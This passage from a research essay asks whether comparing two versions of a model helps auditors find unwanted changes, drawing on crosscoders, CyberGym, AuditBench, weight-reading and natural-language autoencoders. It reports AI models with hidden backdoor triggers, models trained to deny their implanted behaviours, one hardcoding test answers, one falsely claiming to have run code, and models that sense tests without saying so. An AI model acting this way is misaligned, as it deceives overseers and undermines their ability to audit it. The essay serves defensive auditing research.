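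Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a different method in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*. They trained copies of one base model on the same maths problems, some by imitation and some by reinforcement learning, and used a crosscoder to compare each copy with the base model. Imitation produced many latents exclusive to the new model, while reinforcement learning produced few. The exact numbers may be unreliable, because the crosscoder used the kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues found to create false exclusive latents. However, the same contrast also appeared in a different model family.

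### Does the change stay small in long training?

Much of the evidence on reinforcement learning comes from fairly short runs. With longer training, a model may drift further from its base, making a comparison that was manageable early on unmanageable later.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) counted how many weights had changed in published models in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which can hide changes to very small weights. Zhu and colleagues counted weights as unchanged only if both files stored exactly the same value.

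| Training | Unchanged weights, Mukherjee and colleagues | Unchanged weights, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating given answers) | 6–15% | 0.6–18.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, all models | 68.5–96% | 36–92% |
| Longest reinforcement learning runs | 86% after about 8,000 steps | 36–38% after more than 3,000 steps |

Reinforcement learning clearly leaves more weights unchanged, but this is partly due to rounding. Developers commonly store weights in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a step that changes a weight by less than about 1/256 of its value is rounded away in this format. A weight of 0.5 therefore stays at 0.5 unless it moves by about 0.002. Training usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where tiny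 changes add up and may eventually become large enough to appear in the 16-bit version. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, making each step larger, most of the unchanged weights began to change. Still, an auditor examines the stored weights, which are normally the ones people run.

The evidence is mixed on whether longer training changes more weights. The 86% figure is for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which suggests that even long training can leave most weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues also followed a shorter run, in which the unchanged share fell at first and then seemed to settle near 80%. But in Zhu and colleagues' data, the two models with the longest training had a smaller share of unchanged weights than the 46–54% in three others from the same starting model. Those two had also trained on more varied data, so length may not be the only cause. *Sparsity Curse* (2026)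 likewise reports that the number of changed weights kept growing during training.

Zhu and colleagues also report that the strongest patterns in the weights barely rotated, even in the long run. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any small enough change leaves those patterns nearly intact, whether it improves or ruins the model.

The concepts may be less stable than the weights. At five points during training, Shi and colleagues listed the 50 latents most specific to the new model. Many of the same latents stayed on the list throughout imitation training, but during reinforcement learning, successive lists shared almost no latents until near the end. The runs made only one pass through the data, so they don't show what happens in much longer training. If the turnover continues, an auditor who has explained one checkpoint will have to recheck much of that explanation at the next.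 The evidence that long reinforcement learning changes a model only slightly is therefore promising but inconclusive.

### Weights that line up by themselves

Models are easier to compare than programs in one respect, because their weights need no matching. Fine-tuning adjusts the base model's weights in place, so the weight in row 12, column 40 of a table corresponds to the weight in the same position in the fine-tuned model.

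Comparing weights position by position depends on the models' shared history, because even models that do the same thing can have their weights in a different order. Suppose a layer's output is 3 times the activation of one neuron plus 5 times the activation of another. Swapping the two neurons, along with all their connections, leaves the sum unchanged but changes the order of the weights from 3, 5 to 5, 3. Wang randomly reordered the 8,960 neurons in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B in this way. The layer's output stayed the same except for rounding, but the cosine similarity between its weights and the corresponding weights in the chat model fell from about 1 to 0.002.

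Two networks trained from different random starting points generally won't have the same neuron in the same place, so subtracting their weights is meaningless. When Altaf compared the published base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, the similarity was 0.00 throughout, so the developers could not have fine-tuned the listed base. Yet the difference between them had a stable rank 4.4 times below noise, as a real fine-tuning change might. An earlier checkpoint in the same collection had a similarity of 0.995 to the fine-tuned version and was evidently the actual base. An auditor should check the similarity of two models before subtracting their weights.

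A large amount of further training also weakens the match. Wang found similarities of only 0.53 to 0.75 between Qwen2.5 base models and versions given extensive extra pretraining on code or maths. The weights still share a history, but they differ so much that subtracting one set from the other is less likely to isolate a few changes. Comparing adjacent versions helps here, as it does with binaries.

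Comparing weights also assumes that the supplier has not disguised the change. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses a separate test, based on matching activations, for models whose weights someone may have transformed.

Weights can be matched automatically by position, but the matches are harder to interpret than matched functions. An analyst can read two functions that BinDiff has paired and see that the new one rejects numbers above 128. With a pair of weights, an auditor learns only that a number went from 0.031 to 0.029. The auditor can't tell from a weight's position what it contributes to, and many weights act together on any one concept. Crosscoders therefore match concepts instead, but this matching is no longer automatic.

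### No advisory and no decisive test

A security patch usually comes with an advisory that names the product and gives some idea of the flaw. An unintended change in a model has no advisory, because the developer does not know about it. Even in software, flaws are harder to reproduce without such a description. A language model reproduced far fewer Linux flaws when it was not given the developers' short messages. Similarly, in OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, the most important latent ranked much lower when the researchers did not use the questions that brought out the behaviour.

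A developer comparing its own models has a partial substitute, since it knows what data and rewards it used. This knowledge led Anthropic to suspect that particular training scenarios had made its models more alert to tests. An outside auditor rarely has this information, and even a developer may not guess that training a model on bad advice about cars could lead it to recommend bank robbery.

Patch diffing also has a decisive test, an input that breaks the old build but not the patched one. The nearest equivalent for models is a prompt on which the new version misbehaves and the old one does not. A program that writes outside its memory has broken a fixed rule. Misbehavior in a model is harder to judge because people can disagree about, for example, when praise becomes flattery. A model's answers to the same prompt also vary, so the auditor has to compare rates of bad answers. If the new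 model gives three bad answers in 100 and the old one gives one, the difference could easily be chance.

Such a prompt would also show only that the behaviour changed. To connect the change to something inside the model, researchers usually intervene on the activations, and the results can be hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues collected test questions that the base model got wrong and the model trained by reinforcement learning got right. Across five tests, they found 50 latents in one model and 16 in another that were more active in the trained model on these questions. Amplifying these latents made the base models answer between 12% and 56% of the questions correctly.

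This is weaker evidence that the latents carry the improvement than it appears, because the base model had failed every one of these questions and its score could only go up. The tests are multiple choice, mostly with four or five options, so merely scrambling the model's answers would make perhaps a quarter of them correct. The scores range from below that level to well above it. The opposite experiment, which switches the latents off in the trained model, has the same weakness, because that model had answered every question correctly and its score could only go down.

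Comparing an intervention with a similar one makes its result more convincing. For comparison, Galichin and colleagues built a second refusal direction from the latents most active in the base model, and it had much less effect. Even so, their successful direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 to the one that best separates harmful from harmless requests, so it probably captures only part of the mechanism.

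Another option is to repeat the training without the suspected cause. Altaf did this by swapping preference labels, and OpenAI did it by training on correct advice. This is the closest model diffing comes to testing two builds of a program, because it can show that the suspected cause produced the behaviour. It requires the training data and enough compute for a second run, so usually only developers can do it.

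Patch analysts can usually expect a clear answer if they find the right input, while auditors of models often have to settle for several pieces of evidence that agree. But for some patches, such as the Expat update, analysts never find an input that makes the two builds behave differently, and some model behaviours have an unmistakable sign, such as a sleeper agent's fixed phrase.

### What both versions share

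A comparison does not directly reveal what two versions have in common. This is rarely a problem for someone who wants to know which flaw a patch fixed, but it matters much more to someone who wants to know whether a model is safe, because a dangerous capability or an unwanted goal may come from pretraining. If the base model already contained the knowledge needed to make a poison and the chat model retains all of it, comparing them will show no difference in that knowledge.

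Fine-tuning can also hide a capability without removing it. Lindsey and colleagues cite results suggesting that this sometimes happens and is easy to reverse. A comparison might then show the new refusals clearly but not that the capability remains. This matters especially for open models, because anyone who downloads one can remove the refusals with further training.

Supporters of model diffing can reply that the most feared dispositions should arise in later training, and so should appear in the difference between the two models. Lindsey and colleagues point out that many theoretical arguments about risk suggest fine-tuned models are more likely to be dangerous than base models, especially after reinforcement learning. The usual reasoning is that rewarding results can also encourage deception or other unwanted ways of getting them. On this view, what the models share is mostly knowledge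 and language skills, and an auditor loses fairly little by leaving it out.

But training may only activate what the base model already contained. The persona behind GPT-4o's emergent misalignment seems to have existed in the base model, Venhoff and colleagues found most of the reasoning steps there, and refusal in Gemma drew on existing concepts. If a disposition to deceive developed in the same way, the difference between the models might be a modest rise in the activity of an existing latent. Most of the mechanism would then be in what the two models share, which the comparison removes.

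Comparison can still help in that case. Microsoft's patch for the H.323 flaw did not change the faulty helper function, but Flake found it because the patch added a check that guarded a call to it. In the same way, a latent that has become more active can lead an auditor to parts of a model that predate fine-tuning. But this works only if the test prompts make the two models behave differently, because a disposition that neither model shows on those prompts leaves no trace in their activations.

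Comparing two models doesn't reveal the traits they share, so changing the reference model changes what the comparison can find. Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of Llama with Qwen could reveal traits that Qwen acquired in pretraining, which a comparison with Qwen's own base model would miss. But developers pretrain their models on much of the same public text, so two unrelated models may well have learned the same unwanted trait from it.

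## Is comparing two versions easier than understanding one?

Analysts usually want to find a flaw or an unwanted behaviour, and rarely try to understand a whole program or model. They can search one version alone or compare two. Having the earlier version could leave less to search, reduce the time and money a given finding takes, or make the findings more complete. A fair test would give the same investigator the same task with and without the earlier version, and change nothing else.

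### Finding a flaw with and without its patch

In Anthropic's n-day study, Xiao and colleagues did not test Mythos Preview without the diff. With the diff, it triggered seven of the 18 Firefox flaws in all 50 of its attempts at each.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, varied how much a language model knew about each flaw. Their benchmark contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects, and a model succeeds if it produces an input that crashes the old build but not the patched one. Each level adds to the information from the level before:

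| Level | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The old version's source code |
| 1 | A short description of the flaw |
| 2 | A record of where the program crashed |
| 3 | The patch and the fixed source code |

GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0, about 9% at level 1, and a much larger share at levels 2 and 3. It was probably not just remembering flaws from its training data, because at level 0 it also reproduced 3.5% (five) of the 142 flaws that became public after that data ended.

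A patch leaves far less code to search. The median project in CyberGym has 387,491 lines of code, while the median patch changes seven lines. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses CyberGym's level 1 partly because level 3 includes the fix, which gives away part of the solution.

However, no level supplies the patch without the description and the crash location, so the results don't show how much the patch helps by itself. Level 0 is also harder because the model can't know which flaw counts, and it scores nothing if it triggers one that the patched build still has. CyberGym also provides source code, whereas an analyst with only binaries must first match the functions. The resulting diff may be as large as the one for the Windows kernel update, with 3,791 modified functions.

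Some of the tasks are also faulty. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) found inconsistent materials in 338 of them (22.4%). In 110 of these, the description and patch both concern a different flaw from the one in the reference crash report. A model that followed the patch could pass the test by triggering the wrong flaw, so extra information may help less than the results suggest.

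GPT-4.1 is weak by current standards, and newer models find many more flaws unaided. So a patch may now affect how quickly a model finds a flaw more than whether it finds one.

A patch points only to the flaw it fixes, so it doesn't help find a program's other flaws. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the latest source code of 431 projects and let them look for any flaw, the two models found 25 unreported flaws, none of which had a patch.

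### Reading weights as text

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could work out what a small neural network does by reading its weights as a list of numbers. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated this work at the Alan Turing Institute and added their own tests.

One result shows that a model can sometimes understand a whole network without an earlier version to compare it with. Astra wrote the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then separately translated the network into a Python program, without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tried.

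This network was unusually easy to read. It had about 20,000 weights, only about 4% of them nonzero, and Astra had in effect compiled a simple strategy into them. Astra did worse on networks that had learned their games through training. It recognised Whac-A-Mole in all three runs from the nine holes on the board, but wrongly inferred that the player collected moles by stepping on them and should avoid the action that whacks them.

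The researchers also tested whether Astra could find a poisoned language model. They trained small, 190-million-weight models to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They then gave Astra the weights of one poisoned model and one clean one and asked which was poisoned. Astra could read and write files but could not run any code.

In related tests, the choice was between two adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour when added to it, so its file contains only the fine-tuning change. The last column gives the probability of doing at least as well by guessing.

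| Astra had to identify | Correct answers | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| A model poisoned by later fine-tuning | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| An adapter that made the model lie or run scams | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| An adapter with a hidden trigger | 30 of 64 | 73% |

Astra was clearly better than chance at the first and third tasks, but it never found a trigger or described what the poison or the malicious adapters did. With the model poisoned throughout training, it noticed that some rare tokens looked trained in one model and untrained in the other, and concluded that these tokens were the trigger. The difference probably came from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. With the fine-tuned model, it mostly concluded, wrongly, that somebody had trained the model to stop writing early.

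Astra had two models or two adapters in every run and never had to judge a single model, so the study can't show how much the second one helped. The table is therefore not a test of comparison, even though the fine-tuned model may look like the case where an earlier version was available.

The results count against the idea that a smaller difference is easier to read. In the fine-tuning test, the clean model was the poisoned model's own starting point. The researchers think this made the task harder because the fine-tuning had made small changes across all the weights. The task was easier with the model poisoned throughout its training, which was trained separately from the clean one and differed from it much more. A program could have subtracted the two sets of weights in moments, as Khilar's trigger ranking does, so part of the difficulty came from the ban on running code.

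In the test with lying and scamming adapters, Astra also received the base model. The researchers did not repeat the test without it, so it is unclear whether the base model contributed to the 23 correct answers. The test does show that Astra could not explain the behaviour by reading alone, even with both the base model and the isolated change.

### Auditing a model without its original

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI agent could audit one model by itself. The researchers released 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, through conversations that demonstrated it and through invented documents that described it.

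Many of these models confessed when asked about their behaviour, which a deceptive model might not do. The researchers therefore trained them not to confess, again in two ways. Some were trained on example answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. Others were trained on both good and bad examples with a method called KTO, which also discouraged confessions. The KTO models were harder to audit.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, using one extra tool at a time, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

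| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many plain texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the agent's helper supplies | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated tester called Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to write as many as 100 prompts at a time. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat, largely because the agent used them badly or not at all.

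Tools that read or changed activations did worse than the three best prompting tools. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then on examples of discreet answers. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by about four percentage points.

None of AuditBench's 13 tool configurations let the agent compare a model with the original Llama, although anyone can download it. AuditBench therefore shows how well an agent does with one version, but not how much a second would help. Comparing the two might at least have ruled out some false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues note that Llama has quirks of its own, and an agent may report one of these instead of the implanted behaviour.

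Agents can miss the right answer even when they have good evidence, and this would probably also happen with a comparison tool. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

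More direct evidence comes from Google DeepMind's comparison agent, which nearly always beat a single-model agent on subtle changes such as slightly longer answers. This is expected for changes of degree, since someone with only the new model doesn't know how long its answers used to be. But an auditor can tell that an invented citation is wrong without seeing another model. The earlier version may therefore help more with changes in how often or how strongly a model does something than with behaviour that is plainly bad.

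The Activation Difference Lens experiment is no help here, because both of its agents had access to both models.

### Testing a suspicion by training the suspect

One recent method can work with the suspect model alone. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the model on blatant examples of a behaviour the auditor suspects, but let the training change only a random 3–25% of the weights it could normally adjust. If the model already has the behaviour and hides it, this limited training should bring it out, whereas a model without the behaviour should need more. If all those weights can change, both kinds of model learn the behaviour, and if too few can, neither does.

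They measure the result as

R = score after limited training / score after full training

where the score says how strongly the model shows the behaviour. If it reaches 32 after limited training and 50 after full training, R is 0.64.

The researchers first tried this on five small models that misbehaved only when told in their instructions that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting tricks drew out the bad behaviour from them no more often than from clean models. But when training could change only 5% of the weights, every model with a hidden behaviour learned faster than its clean counterpart to show that behaviour openly.

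The researchers then dropped the clean models and used unrelated behaviours as controls. Four of the five models learned their own hidden behaviour much more readily than the other four behaviours. The exception was the model whose hidden behaviour was doing only part of a long task, which none of the models learned easily.

The method also worked on behaviour nobody had planted for the test. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that make it do this, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0 for the other two behaviours.

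Unrelated behaviours are imperfect controls, because some things are harder to teach than others. Qwen's safety training may make it slow to learn to recommend drugs, which would widen the gap whether or not the false claims were already a hidden habit. Dividing by the score after full training only partly corrects for this. Training an earlier version on the same examples would be a better check. Kane and colleagues did something like this with seven models from a second AuditBench set, which Sheshadri and colleagues built on Qwen3-14B instead of Llama. All seven learned related behaviours more readily than the original Qwen3-14B did. So the method can work without an earlier version, but it probably gives clearer results with one.

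The method also requires the auditor to suspect a particular behaviour already and to collect examples of it, although related examples were good enough in the AuditBench test. It doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives wrong answers, nor have they compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Translating activations into text

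Comparing two models is attractive mainly because a whole model is so hard to understand. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain networks fully, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a full explanation has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move away from full reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

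Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language is proving easier. Anthropic already uses tools that do this in some of its monitors for deployed models, though Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence. These tools are becoming more important because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one of these tools from two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe a list of activations in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If h is the original list and ĥ the rebuilt one, training rewards descriptions that make

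‖h − ĥ‖²

small. A sparse autoencoder has the same goal, but it passes the information through latents, which someone then has to label. Here the description is already in words.

In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic had found evidence of unspoken test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 by comparing two checkpoints, whereas this tool could find it in the activations of a single checkpoint. On an auditing benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, agents that used the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

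The main weakness of this method is that its descriptions may be inaccurate. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check a description directly. Instead, they judge it by how accurately the activation can be reconstructed from it. But training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the two copies could develop wording that allows accurate reconstruction but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used other methods to confirm their audit findings.

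Good translation would weaken the case for comparison, because it makes a single version easier to read. It can also reveal things that both versions have in common, which a comparison leaves out. But it does little to reduce the amount of reading. A translator can produce a description for every token of every conversation, and Goworek and colleagues point out that another of Anthropic's tools produces more text about a model's internal activity than the model itself produces. Someone still has to decide which descriptions matter. Comparing the descriptions for two versions would be one way to choose, so translation could make comparison more useful.

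Networks may never have been as tangled as most researchers thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in a well-known image model, and that ordinary changes to the design make 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata also believes that most neurons are now understandable even in the largest language models, but presents this as a working hypothesis.

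If Cammarata is right, studying one version directly becomes much more practical, but comparing two would also become easier. Fine-tuning normally leaves each neuron in its place, so an analyst could compare the same neuron in both versions without a crosscoder. There would still be an enormous number of neurons, but the list of those whose role had changed might be short.

### The cost of a trusted reference

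Comparison requires an earlier version, which can be hard to get. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce 150 software flaws from public reports. The researchers could not reproduce 32 of them, in eight cases because the vulnerable version of an open-source program was no longer available. Outside auditors of commercial models rarely have access to the base model. With open models, the listed base may be wrong, as Altaf found with OLMo 2.

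The earlier version also has to be trustworthy. Goworek and colleagues told Astra that one of its two models was clean, but a real auditor has no such assurance. A comparison would miss a backdoor that both versions share. To be sure the earlier version is clean, someone would have to audit it by itself, which comparison was supposed to avoid. A version that millions of people have used is a safer choice than an unknown one, but ordinary use may never set off a rare trigger.

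Reviewing every update does not remove these problems, because misses add up. Suppose ten updates each contain one harmful change and a reviewer catches 90% of such changes. The chance of catching all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Slow drift is even harder to notice. If each update makes flattering answers 2 percentage points more common, a reviewer who reads 200 answers from each version can expect to find only four more flattering answers in the newer one, which might easily be chance. After ten updates, the rate is 20 points higher. Comparing the newest version with the oldest would reveal the increase, but it would also show everything else that has changed.

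Changes that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. One update might make a model better at recognising tests, and a later one might reward it for behaving well on them. A reviewer could reasonably approve both and miss that the model now behaves well mainly on inputs it recognises as tests.

Even if every review were perfect, together they would explain only what changed since the first version. Flake's analyst could carry notes from one build to the next because somebody had already studied the first build, but nobody has comparable notes on a large base model.
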